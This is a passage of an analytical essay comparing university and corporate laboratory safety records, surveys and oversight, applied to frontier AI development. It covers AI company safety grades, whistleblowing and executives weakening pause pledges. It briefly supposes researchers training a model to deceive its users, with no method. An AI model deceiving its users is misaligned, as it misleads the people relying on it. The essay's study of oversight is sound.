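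More accidents go uncounted at the government level. Undark notes that some US states exempt public universities from reporting workplace injuries. Ménard and Trant write that, as far as they know, neither OSHA nor any of Canada's 13 provincial and territorial safety boards has ever compiled the laboratory accidents reported to it.

These findings come from academic laboratories, but companies probably don't hear of every accident either. According to Slate, the big research companies include safety in a laboratory chief's annual evaluation, and a significant violation counts against the chief permanently. That gives the chief a strong reason to prevent accidents, but also some reason not to hear about small ones. An anonymous reader of Chemjobber's blog claimed that workers at one large company hid minor injuries to avoid an investigation and a note on their file. Nobody has confirmed this,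 but the incentive is real. The true gap in accident rates is narrower than it looks if companies under-report more than universities, and wider if they under-report less.

### Canada's mandatory reports

The best available comparison comes from biology. Anyone in Canada who works with human pathogens or toxins above the lowest of four risk groups must hold a federal licence and report every exposure incident, meaning an event in which someone may have come into contact with the material in a way that could cause illness. Typical cases are a needle stick or a culture plate opened on an ordinary bench instead of in a ventilated safety cabinet. The Public Health Agency of Canada has collected these reports since December 2015. Universities and companies fill in the same forms under the same law, which is not true of the American figures.

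The agency calculates each year's rate as the number of confirmed incidents per 1,000 active licences. The rates below are averages of the yearly rates from 2016 to 2023, from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). The numbers of people cover 2016 to 2024 and come from *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026).

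| Sector | Incidents per 1,000 licences, yearly mean | People affected | Of whom infected (confirmed or suspected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health (government) | 165.3 | 124 | 4 |
| Veterinary and animal health (government) | 123.7 | 24 | 3 |
| Academic | 106.9 | 193 | 13 |
| Hospital | 106.5 | 596 | 11 |
| Private industry | 11.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Environmental health (government) | 10.5 | 2 | 0 |

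The academic rate is 9.3 times the private one, not far from the executives' 11, though it measures something quite different.

One year of Canadian data shows how the calculation works and how fragile it is. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 confirmed incidents across 216 academic licences and 4 across 533 private ones.

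- Academic: 32 ÷ 216 × 1,000 = 148.1 incidents per 1,000 licences.
- Private: 4 ÷ 533 × 1,000 = 7.5 incidents per 1,000 licences.

The ratio for 2023 is 19.7, twice the long-run average, but it is based on only four private incidents. Chance could easily have made that two, which would have raised the ratio to 39, or eight, which would have lowered it to under 10. The eight-year average is the better guide.

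### How much work a licence covers

The number of licences is a poor measure of activity. Every Canadian university and college that works with these pathogens needs a licence, and the academic sector had 216 in 2023. A large university can have dozens of professors who grow bacteria or viruses, so many academic licences probably cover several research groups each, while a private licence can belong to a small company with one laboratory. The agency does not publish how many people or rooms each licence covers.

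The two rates would be equal if the average academic licence covered 9.3 times as much hands-on work as the average private one. A factor of two or three is easy to believe. A factor of nine seems high, but nobody has the data to rule it out.

Under-reporting could account for some of the rest. In 2023 an on-site inspection found exposure incidents, some dating back to 2016, that the facility should have reported to the agency years earlier. They more than doubled one of the agency's measures of reporting delay. Nafees and colleagues do not say which sector the facility belonged to, and the agency cannot estimate under-reporting by sector. The two effects multiply, so the entire gap would disappear if an academic licence covered three times as much work as a private one and companies reported a third as large a share of their incidents as academic laboratories did.

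Infections give a rough check on whether universities simply report more trivial events than companies, because a sick worker is harder to overlook than a pricked finger. If they did, a smaller share of the people in their reports should have fallen ill. But 13 of the 193 people affected in academic laboratories (6.7%) had confirmed or suspected infections, against 4 of 100 in private ones. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but the comparison doesn't support that explanation.

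Facilities also choose their own sector and may choose only one, so a university hospital can register as academic. This probably matters little for the comparison with companies, because the hospital and academic averages are almost identical.

### Different work

Even if people in academic and private laboratories worked the same number of hours, their risks would differ. Among people affected in academic laboratories, 30.1% were doing research on live animals at the time, slightly more than were doing microbiology, and needles or other sharp objects caused 39.9% of the exposures. In private laboratories, most of the people affected were doing microbiology, and the usual cause was a problem with a procedure. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies, hospitals and public health laboratories do more repetitive, standardized testing, which is less risky per hour than injecting animals that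 may move.

Moray Stark, chemistry safety officer at the University of York in England, made a similar point to Evans. Research-intensive universities work on a very wide range of topics, often in new fields, while most companies keep to a fairly narrow area of chemistry. Some of the companies' advantage may therefore come from doing routine work rather than from how they are managed. Training a frontier AI model is not routine, so in this respect a frontier AI company is more like a university biology department than a company that runs standard tests.

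Public health laboratories make it even harder to read the rates as a measure of good management. They are government laboratories with professional staff and standard procedures, and the people affected by their incidents had a median of 11 years' experience, the most of any sector. Yet they have the highest rate, which rose to 261.9 per 1,000 licences in 2024. Tran and colleagues know of no evidence that these laboratories' practices are riskier, and point out that the sector has few licences, so each incident has a large effect on its rate.

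Volume of work and willingness to report may also affect the rates. In public health laboratories, only 4.8% of the people affected received no follow-up such as first aid or a medical consultation, the lowest share of any sector, compared with 25% in private industry. Laboratories that follow up nearly every exposure probably record nearly all of them too. The government's environmental health laboratories, however, have a lower rate than private companies. The rates of public health and environmental health laboratories differ by a factor of about 16, more than those of universities and companies do. The kind of work, and how much of it each licence covers, must explain a large part of that difference, and could explain much of the difference between universities and companies.

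Problems with protective equipment were involved in the exposures of about a quarter or more of the people affected in academic and veterinary laboratories, but fewer than one in ten of those affected in private and public health laboratories. This does suggest a difference in discipline. It fits what investigators found at UCLA and is hard to explain by the size of a licence.

### Fewer incidents, more people

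Incidents were rarer in private laboratories than in academic ones but affected more people on average. In 2024 the averages were 4.00 and 0.79 people per incident, respectively.

The likely reason the academic average is below one exposed person per incident is the way the agency keeps its records. An incident can remain recorded as confirmed after investigators decide that a person was not exposed. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports that facilities first named 819 people in the 361 incidents from 2016 to 2022, and that the agency later ruled out 38 of those people. If the person ruled out was the only one in an incident, the incident still counts, with zero people exposed. The 2023 figures fit this explanation. That year's 85 people in 63 incidents average 1.35 per incident, but the published average is 1.57,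 which is the result if nine incidents had no exposed people and the agency left them out of the division. In 2024 the agency divided by all the incidents, so enough incidents with no exposed people could bring the academic average below one.

The gap between the sectors is smaller if we count exposed people instead of incidents. Assuming the 2023 licence numbers are typical of the whole period, academic laboratories had 4.8 times as many exposed people per licence as private ones (193 people on 216 licences against 100 on 533), about half the ratio for incidents. The same calculation for infections gives 8.0, although it rests on only four private cases. In private industry, 35% of exposed people were in exposures that the facility itself rated as moderately severe, the largest share of any sector. Companies may have larger teams at work around each accident, or they may report only the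 more serious ones.

Someone choosing a job would want to know the chance of exposure per person, while someone choosing a custodian for a dangerous object would care more about how many people a single failure reaches. On the second measure, the private laboratories did worse in 2024. Balbontin and colleagues found no incident that the reporting facility rated catastrophic and only two that it rated major. The Canadian data describe small, frequent accidents, whereas fears about frontier AI models mainly concern rare, large ones. T2's neighbours could not have foreseen its reactor explosion from an injury rate calculated the week before.

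### Students and beginners

Students made up 44.6% of the people affected in academic laboratories. This figure alone cannot show whether students are especially accident-prone, because it also depends on how much of the bench work they do. If students do 60% of the bench work, they are affected less often than their share of it would predict, and if they do 20%, they are affected more than twice as often. For this reason, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn against reading their percentages as measures of risk.

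Inexperience probably matters. Students affected in 2024 had a median of zero years of laboratory experience, against 8.5 for technicians. Chemjobber thought it unfair to compare the injury rates of Dow's staff with those of graduate students, because the median age of American Chemical Society members working in industry was 48 in 2010.

Whether accident rates should be adjusted for experience depends on what they are used for. A comparison of how well universities and companies manage safety should match beginners with beginners, so that a difference in experience isn't mistaken for a difference in management. The rates shouldn't be adjusted when deciding where to keep something dangerous, because universities exist partly to train beginners, who will handle whatever the university holds. Adjusting for experience would remove one of the main reasons to worry about universities as custodians.

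### What would settle it

The agency already has a legal reporting requirement, a common form and nine years of records. It lacks the denominator needed to calculate accident rates, which is also missing for AI incidents. Licence holders would need to report how many people work with pathogens, for how many hours, in which risk groups and on what kind of task. They would also need to report the experience of everyone in the laboratory, including those who never have an accident, so that accident rates could be compared between first-year students and first-year company technicians doing the same job.

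Recording hours worked would not fix under-reporting, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample of licensed laboratories in each sector, compare first-aid logs and medical records with the reports on file, and publish the share of incidents that were missing. The agency, not the licence holder, should assign each laboratory to a sector. Reports would also have to cover exposures of family members and neighbours outside the building, since a custodian's worst failures happen there.

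Chemistry is much further from an answer, because neither the United States nor Canada collects data on chemical laboratory accidents in one place. Even with perfect forms, an answer for pathogens would take time, because Canada would need 25 years to collect a hundred private incidents at the 2023 pace of four a year.

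## What surveys of safety culture show

Calculating an accident rate requires knowing how much work was done, and nobody has that figure for universities or companies. Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking researchers about their own habits, so the results can be given as a share of respondents. They also cover days when nobody gets hurt and no report reaches a regulator.

Most of these surveys try to measure safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation's members act when safety takes time or money. Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories*, look for it in actions that go beyond compliance with the rules. The Texas Tech students who made 10 grams of an explosive broke no written rule, but in a group with a strong safety culture they would probably still have asked a professor.

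In 2012 about 2,400 scientists, mostly American and British, answered the first international survey of laboratory safety. Of these, 86% said their laboratories were safe places to work, though just under half had been injured there, according to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*. Most of the injuries were minor, such as cuts and needle pricks, so some of these people could reasonably feel safe. It is more worrying that only 60% had been trained on the specific hazards they worked with.

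### The same questions for universities and companies

UCLA's Center for Laboratory Safety, which the university founded after Sheri Sangji's death, commissioned the 2012 survey. BioRAFT, a company that sells safety compliance software, and the publisher of *Nature* helped run it. *Laboratory safety attitudes and practices* (Schröder, Huang and colleagues, 2015) analysed the American answers, which came from 991 people in academic laboratories, 133 in government laboratories and 120 in private industry.

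| What respondents reported | Academic | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the organisation's risk assessment form | 18% | 51% | 43% |
| Wearing a laboratory coat consistently | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Wearing eye protection consistently | 61% | 76% | 83% |

Academics came last on all three. With only 120 industry respondents, chance alone could move the industry figures by six to nine percentage points either way, but that is too little to close a gap of more than 20 points. The difference between government and industry on risk assessment could easily be chance. Ménard and Trant's figure of 36% for government would put companies first, but the study's own abstract has 51%.

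The three groups were much alike in other ways. Most respondents said they had received training before their first experiments, though about a quarter had received none on the hazardous materials or procedures their work required. In all three sectors, researchers rated their work as less risky than their employers did. Better training or greater fear therefore doesn't seem to explain why company chemists wear lab coats more often.

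A more likely reason is that companies leave less to individual judgment. In academic and government laboratories, people were more likely to wear protective equipment if they believed their work was high-risk. Schröder and colleagues do not report this link for companies, where many chemists may wear a lab coat simply because their employer requires it, as Norac did. If so, company workers are protected even when they underestimate a danger, as researchers in every sector seem to do.

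Such rules help only against dangers that someone has foreseen, in AI as with latex gloves and dimethylmercury. Researchers who are used to relying on rules may be no better than academics at spotting a new danger.

The 2012 survey suggests that a law can change laboratory habits at least as much as whether a company or a university runs the laboratory. British law requires risk assessments, and almost two-thirds of the British scientists surveyed used their organisation's approved form for them. A quarter of the Americans used such a form, and more than half assessed risk informally. The gap between the two countries is about 40 points, wider than the 25 points between American companies and American universities. The British figure covers scientists in every sector, so it does not show how British universities compare with British companies.

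A completed form is evidence of compliance but perhaps of little else. Two-fifths of respondents thought their training was more about complying with regulations than about making the laboratory safer. One wrote that extra paperwork, if anything, made a laboratory less safe.

### Supervisors and the people they supervise

Within universities, the principal investigator seems to matter a great deal to safety. Among junior academics whose principal investigators did not actively support safety, 72% had witnessed or experienced three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose principal investigators actively checked that people were working safely. Imke Schröder, the lead author, called the relationship "not necessarily causal". People who have seen several colleagues hurt may also judge their principal investigator more harshly, which would produce the same pattern.

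The 72% and 36% figures both look too high. Only 30% of all respondents said they had witnessed even one major injury, defined as one needing medical attention, so it is hard to see how 36% of junior academics with attentive supervisors could have seen three or more. The two figures may be shares of only the respondents who had seen a major injury, or junior American academics may have unusually dangerous jobs. In either case, the gap between the figures is more informative than the figures themselves.

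Schröder added that in some cases a laboratory supervisor who actively monitors safety can do as much good as a faculty member. The case against universities as custodians rests partly on professors being too busy to supervise, but a university could hire someone else to do it. Grants may rarely cover the salary, though that is a funding problem rather than something inherent to academic research.

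Senior and junior scientists also described their laboratories differently. About 40% of the juniors said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26% of the seniors. Only 12% of the juniors said that safety came before every other priority, compared with 36% of the seniors. The juniors spent longer at the bench, so their account is probably more accurate. A survey answered mainly by professors or managers is therefore likely to make a laboratory look safer than it is.

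### Whether people do what they report

Ménard and Trant object that all of this rests on what people reported about themselves. Researchers know they ought to wear eye protection, and some will say they do when they don't, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Nobody had checked the answers by watching people work. Ménard and Trant also found no study that linked researchers' attitudes to safety with what they did in the laboratory or how often they had accidents.

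People who value safety do not always work safely. Ménard and Trant describe a pilot study of 56 people in Canadian laboratories, in which 88% called safety a high priority but only 40% said they always wore protective equipment when working. If everyone answered both questions, nearly half must have called safety a high priority but reported sometimes going without the equipment. In another study, students who took safety training reported better knowledge and attitudes afterwards but no safer behaviour. According to Ménard and Trant, researchers can feel safe despite the injuries around them because carelessness has become so normal in universities that insiders no longer notice it.

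These objections seriously weaken the evidence from questions about priorities and feelings. They matter less for the comparison of universities with companies, because exaggeration distorts a comparison only if one side exaggerates more. If company chemists really wore coats no more often than academics, about a quarter of the company chemists who claimed the habit would have to be exaggerating while every academic told the truth. Employees might have more reason to exaggerate than students, but the survey was anonymous. Investigators' observations at UCLA and the lower share of equipment problems in Canada's private laboratories also agree with the survey answers.

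The way the survey recruited respondents is another weakness. The organisers e-mailed scientists who had registered on Nature's website, and asked research leaders to pass the survey on to their groups. Nobody knows how the people who completed nearly 100 questions about safety differed from those who ignored the e-mail. The 120 industry respondents may be especially unrepresentative, since industrial chemists who register on a journal's website are probably closer to academic research than most. Their employers may also be larger and better run than a firm like T2 Laboratories.

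### A smaller survey in 2019 and 2020

Ezenwa and colleagues surveyed universities and companies again in 2019 and 2020, through two research centres linked to Purdue University. They approached the heads of about 150 chemistry and chemical engineering laboratories at five universities and received 31 responses, some incomplete. They sent a different questionnaire to about 60 companies, and 26 completed it.

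The academic answers were fairly encouraging. About 79% of respondents said their group gave new members laboratory-specific training, and 69% said it had a process for reviewing new or modified experiments, the safeguard missing at Texas Tech. Sixteen people rated how thorough these reviews were, giving an average of 3.9 out of 5. But half of those asked did not know whether their department kept a database of safety incidents.

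Most respondents also thought their own group had a stronger safety culture than their department or university. Some of them may have been right, since people who answer a voluntary safety survey probably care more about safety than most, as Ezenwa and colleagues acknowledge. But more than half the respondents were principal investigators, and the 2012 survey showed that senior scientists tend to give more favorable accounts.

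The company questionnaire mostly covered how firms evaluate hazards. Most said they collected data on the heat a reaction gives off, the temperature at which its ingredients become unstable, and whether the chemicals could attack the equipment. T2's owners lacked this kind of information about their second reaction. The answers show that established companies know how to look for such dangers, but not that they have a better safety culture than universities, because nobody asked the two groups the same questions.

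### How AI researchers talk about risk

No published survey has asked university and company AI researchers the same questions about their safety habits. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest. It is the interview study in which an academic spoke of the risk of being taken for a crackpot.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers.

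The company researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of the risks, and one was impressed that leaders raised the risks themselves. The academics described more scepticism. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the risks, and a professor said that in academia people who don't criticise appear not to know enough. A company researcher made the harshest remark about universities, that an academic who raised the risks might lose funding, but this is only an outsider's impression.

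The difference in what people feel able to discuss is real, but the reasons for it complicate the comparison. Some participants pointed out that researchers who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for frontier companies, so the companies may have hired people who were already open about the subject rather than made them so. Sceptical participants added that companies answer to investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems will do. When a company plans to automate AI research, discussing the danger frankly can also promote its product.

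Openness does not guarantee care either. In the 1840s the German chemist Justus von Liebig told a new student that anyone who wanted to become a chemist had to ruin his health. Ménard and Trant cite this to show how long chemists have treated injury as part of the job. The interviews did not cover what company researchers do when a precaution would delay a launch, which a survey of safety culture needs to cover.

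The academics' reluctance may already be fading. Field and colleagues note that the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main academic meetings in AI, scheduled a 2026 workshop on self-improving AI.

Larger surveys of AI researchers have asked mostly about opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that most of nearly 4,000 researchers were mainly concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI. Neither measured how carefully researchers work. In chemistry, people who rated their risk as low were less likely to wear a lab coat, so opinions about danger might predict habits in AI too, but nobody has tested this.

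### Asking the staff of AI companies

A survey by Movchan Agency asked people who work on AI whether they had ever kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% said they had. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing unvested company shares.

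The 82% figure is weak evidence about safety culture at frontier companies. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who let an inflated sales claim pass counts the same as someone who suppressed a warning about a dangerous model. "AI workers" is also a far broader group than the staff of frontier companies. The reasons people gave are more useful, because they point to a pressure that academic laboratories mostly lack. A doctoral student may fear a professor's disapproval but does not usually risk losing shares.

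A better survey is under way. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, developed an anonymous questionnaire with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what might worry them, what stops them speaking up and how their company handles concerns. To keep outsiders from answering, AIWI includes questions about trivial details that only employees would know. AIWI plans to publish a report.

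AIWI's questionnaire, like the 2012 survey, goes to the people doing the work. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI does not compare or rank companies. This protects respondents, who might otherwise fear being identified, and removes their reason to flatter or punish an employer, but it also means the results will not show whether one company is more careful than another. The survey does not cover universities.

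Until that report appears, the public has to rely on individual accounts. WBHP's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, criticised the company's culture in an essay in October 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarises a November 2026 Axios report in which staff at the two companies accused their managers of putting the race to lead in AI ahead of safety. These accounts come from people in a position to know, but they probably overrepresent critics, because employees who are satisfied with their company's precautions seldom write about them.

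Surveys of AI researchers could avoid the weakness that Ménard and Trant found in the chemistry surveys. Most AI research happens on computers, which can record who ran which model, on which machine and with what restrictions. Surveyors could ask people in universities and companies whether they isolate a model before testing it for dangerous abilities, then check a sample of the answers against these records. Checking chemists' answers in the same way would require an observer in the lab. However, companies would have to open their records to outsiders, and many university groups may keep no such records.

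### Grading companies' policies

The best-known comparison of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. This edition covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to June 3. Seven reviewers graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and preparations against a catastrophe. They used 37 indicators based on published documents, test results and a questionnaire for the companies. One reviewer, David Krueger, also co-wrote the interview study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

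Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- for its preparations against a catastrophe. The spread suggests that being run by a company guarantees little about a laboratory's safety, although the grades differ partly because some companies publish more than others.

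These grades do not measure safety culture, because the reviewers judged policies, test results and public conduct, and the questionnaire went to the companies rather than to a sample of their staff. The equivalent in chemistry would be asking UCLA's administration whether its researchers wore laboratory coats. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies in the previous edition had returned the questionnaire. Future of Life Institute (2025) prints earlier answers, in which the Chinese company Zhipu AI preferred not to say whether it had a whistleblowing policy for staff who report wrongdoing. xAI said it had one but kept it private because it applied only to employees.

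A company's written whistleblowing policy can be far from its actual culture. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies' policies item by item. Only three companies earned any points for provisions specific to AI safety, and none earned points for training staff in how the system works. OpenAI is one of the companies that publish their policies, and it describes its policy as protecting employees' right to raise issues about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026). Employees and outsiders can read a published policy to see what the company has promised, but they can't tell from it whether employees who relied on the promise later regretted it.

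The clearest case is Meta, whose whistleblowing policy earned reasonable scores in the 2026 edition. But in its recommendations to the company, the institute wrote that the policy is "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement", a contract that forbids criticism of the company, and by other suppression of dissent. Employees deciding whether to report a problem would probably give more weight to how Meta had treated earlier critics than to the policy itself.

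The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. These changes are closer to evidence about safety culture than any policy score, because they show what executives chose when keeping a promise seemed likely to hurt the company. They don't show how the engineers who test the models behave. Those engineers may be as careful as Norac's chemists or as casual as Harran's group. The institute does not grade universities, whose AI laboratories seldom publish safety policies that reviewers could assess.

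## Who can inspect a laboratory and stop its work

A safety policy only works if somebody can hold researchers to it. Many people are allowed to inspect a laboratory, but fewer can give it instructions, and very few can order it to stop work. They include inspectors, regulators and funders outside the institution, and managers, safety officers and board members inside it. Insiders usually know the work better, but outsiders lose less when it stops.

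### Workplace safety law and funders

The main US workplace safety law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, covers nearly everyone working in a chemical company's laboratories but generally excludes university students who are not on the payroll.

The federal law also does not cover state employees, including those at public universities, and each state decides whether to run a program that does. After the Texas Tech explosion, the Chemical Safety Board noted that Texas had passed no law to create one. Even a salaried chemist at the university therefore lacked the protection that a company chemist in Texas would have had. Texas Tech wrote its chemical safety plan voluntarily.

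Where the law applies, inspectors can fine an employer more easily than they can stop an experiment. Federal inspectors who find an immediate danger can urge the employer to remove it, but they need a court order to force a shutdown. California's inspectors can close off a dangerous area or machine on their own authority. The Chemical Safety Board can only investigate and make recommendations. Inspectors tend to arrive after an accident, because no agency has enough of them to visit every laboratory regularly.

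Funders could act earlier, because most academic projects cannot begin without their money. The funder of the Texas Tech project set safety terms for explosives only after the accident. Every university on the project then voluntarily stopped its work with explosives until independent experts audited the laboratories' written procedures. The pause lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months at its partners.

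This is a better record of stopping than critics of universities might expect, although the universities stopped only after a serious injury. They could pause partly because no competitor was about to take their customers, though the pause probably delayed students' degrees. A frontier AI company that stopped for ten months would lose far more, so the universities' voluntary pause is weak evidence that companies would do the same.

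### Rules for dangerous biology

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, publishes guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), the guidelines apply to institutions that receive NIH money for any such research. A university that accepts one of these grants must therefore follow them in all its recombinant DNA work, whoever funds it. It must also have a biosafety committee, with at least two members from outside the university, to review the experiments. A professor who ignores the committee puts colleagues' grants at risk as well, so the administration has a strong reason to back the committee.

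A company that takes no NIH money has no such duty. Many of these companies follow the guidelines anyway, and the NIH lets them register a biosafety committee voluntarily, but they can stop following the guidelines if they choose. In this area, the law is stricter for universities than for companies, which is the opposite of what one might expect from the accident records.

The government lists pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture as select agents. Anyone who wants to keep one must register, whether in a university, a company or a government laboratory. Staff undergo federal background checks, and the government reviews certain experiments before they begin. In 2022, 187 registered organisations had laboratories at the second-highest level of containment and eight had laboratories at the highest. The Congressional Research Service describes the select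 agent rules as the only federal biosafety rules with legally enforceable penalties; the others depend mostly on the threat of losing federal money.

In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered Texas A&M University to stop all its work with listed agents after the university failed to report that a laboratory worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease. The university later paid a $1 million penalty. The agency could act without a court order or the professors' agreement because holding the agents without its permission is illegal.

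A local government can also set binding rules for both academic and commercial laboratories. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments. In 1977 it passed an ordinance requiring everyone in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, including companies with no federal money. Cambridge later became one of the world's main biotechnology centers, so a binding rule need not drive companies away. It helped that the rule was clear and that other places were debating their own restrictions.

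Federal policy has changed since the Congressional Research Service's report. A stricter policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for such research and told the White House science office to replace the policy. Under the order, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. Since June 2025, the NIH has also required institutions to publish minutes of their biosafety committee meetings.

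These changes mainly tighten control over researchers who take federal money. The government can attach conditions to its grants, but it generally needs a statute to command a company that takes no grants. The order also asked for a strategy to govern research without federal funding, including proposals for new legislation if existing powers were not enough.

A safety rule for AI attached to federal grants would have a much more serious version of the same gap. It would cover academic groups with a handful of chips and miss almost all frontier development, which investors and customers fund. A rule modelled on the select agent program would cover both. But biologists know which bacterium they are ordering before it arrives, whereas developers learn what a model can do by training it, so regulators could not check a planned model against a list of dangerous abilities.

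### Safety offices and UCLA's reforms

Inside a university, the safety office inspects laboratories most often but usually has the least authority over the scientists who run them. Texas Tech's office could only advise. UCLA's office let Patrick Harran postpone the follow-up to a bad inspection, and the fire that killed Sangji broke out before the follow-up took place. An officer who wants to close a professor's laboratory needs the backing of a dean or provost, who may be reluctant to offend a scientist who brings in grants. A company's safety officer may meet the same reluctance in a profitable division, but someone with authority over both the officer and the laboratory chief can settle the matter quickly.

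Professors' autonomy explains only part of this. Academic freedom protects their choice of what to study and publish, but it does not obviously cover letting students handle flammable liquids while wearing synthetic sweaters. Biosafety committees have long been able to refuse a professor's experiment without ending academic freedom. University administrators gave chemists more discretion than academic freedom requires.

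After Sangji's death UCLA narrowed that discretion. It inspected laboratories more strictly, made protective clothing compulsory and supplied flame-resistant coats for work with materials that catch fire in air. It also required every principal investigator to complete a new hazard assessment, listing the dangers in the laboratory and the equipment each one called for. The Regents' 2012 agreement with prosecutors made safety commitments enforceable in court. The university came under this strict outside oversight only because prosecutors had charged it with crimes.

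The effect of the reforms is difficult to measure. Inspectors can count how many people wear lab coats, but people can easily put one on for the day of an inspection. Injuries matter more, but the recorded number should rise after a university teaches its staff to report them, even if its laboratories are getting safer. Serious burns are rare enough that a few good years could be luck. UCLA also changed its rules, inspections and training at about the same time, so even a clear fall in injuries would not show which change was responsible. The strongest evidence for the reforms is only that they put in place the coat, the training and the check on the supervisor that were missing on the day of the fire.

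### Ethics review of university AI research

No safety office inspects a university's AI group to find out what its models can do. The nearest equivalent is the institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins and can suspend it later. Federal rules require this review for federally funded research, and most universities apply it more widely. A company needs it only for certain kinds of work, such as federally funded studies and trials of new drugs.

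The board's job is to protect the people who take part in research. If researchers ask volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure with a chatbot, to learn whether it gives dangerous advice, the board will look at consent, privacy and the volunteers' welfare. If the same researchers train a model to deceive its users and test it only on other software, the board usually has nothing to review because the study has no human subjects.

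The federal rules go further and tell boards that they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when weighing a study's risks, and so to disregard later misuse. The rule has a sensible purpose, because a board that could block any study with unwelcome implications might become a censor. But it means a university can have a rigorous ethics board and still have nobody who asks whether an AI project could harm outsiders.

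Stanford University tried to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and society review*. Applicants to the university's own AI grant program had to write down how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then commented, sometimes over several rounds, and the program released no money until the process was complete. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

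Those answers are encouraging, though researchers who have just received a grant have some reason to speak well of the process that released it. The survey also measured whether people thought differently, not whether their research did less harm. The timing is more interesting. Stanford asked the question when researchers most wanted something from the university, an opportunity the funder of the Texas Tech project did not use. But the review covers only people who want the money. A doctoral student who downloads a model with public weights and retrains it on a borrowed machine needs no grant, and nobody checks a year later whether funded researchers kept to the precautions in their proposals.

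### Frontier safety frameworks and company boards

Companies that build frontier AI models say more about misuse. Most leading ones publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what precautions it will take if it finds them. For example, a framework might state that if a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will block requests for such help and guard the model's weights more closely before releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has compared these policies and found that they share many components.

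A framework resembles the written limit that Texas Tech lacked, and it lets employees and outsiders see when a company has crossed that limit. But the company writes the limit, runs the tests, interprets the results and can revise the text, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected to the dropped commitment and to Anthropic's second, weaker compliance framework, which he said had no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model and aggressively filtering biological requests.

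Amodei may be right that the company has sacrificed a good deal, and early safety policies surely contained rules that later proved silly. But flexibility is an awkward defense of a safety limit. The reason to set a limit in advance is that the people in charge will be under pressure when it applies, and a limit they can revise then gives little protection against that pressure.

Boards of directors are supposed to restrain executives and have the legal power to do so. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, has a board-level Safety and Security Committee that can delay the release of a model. On paper, this is the strongest internal check among the institutions considered so far, since no university committee has comparable authority over AI research.

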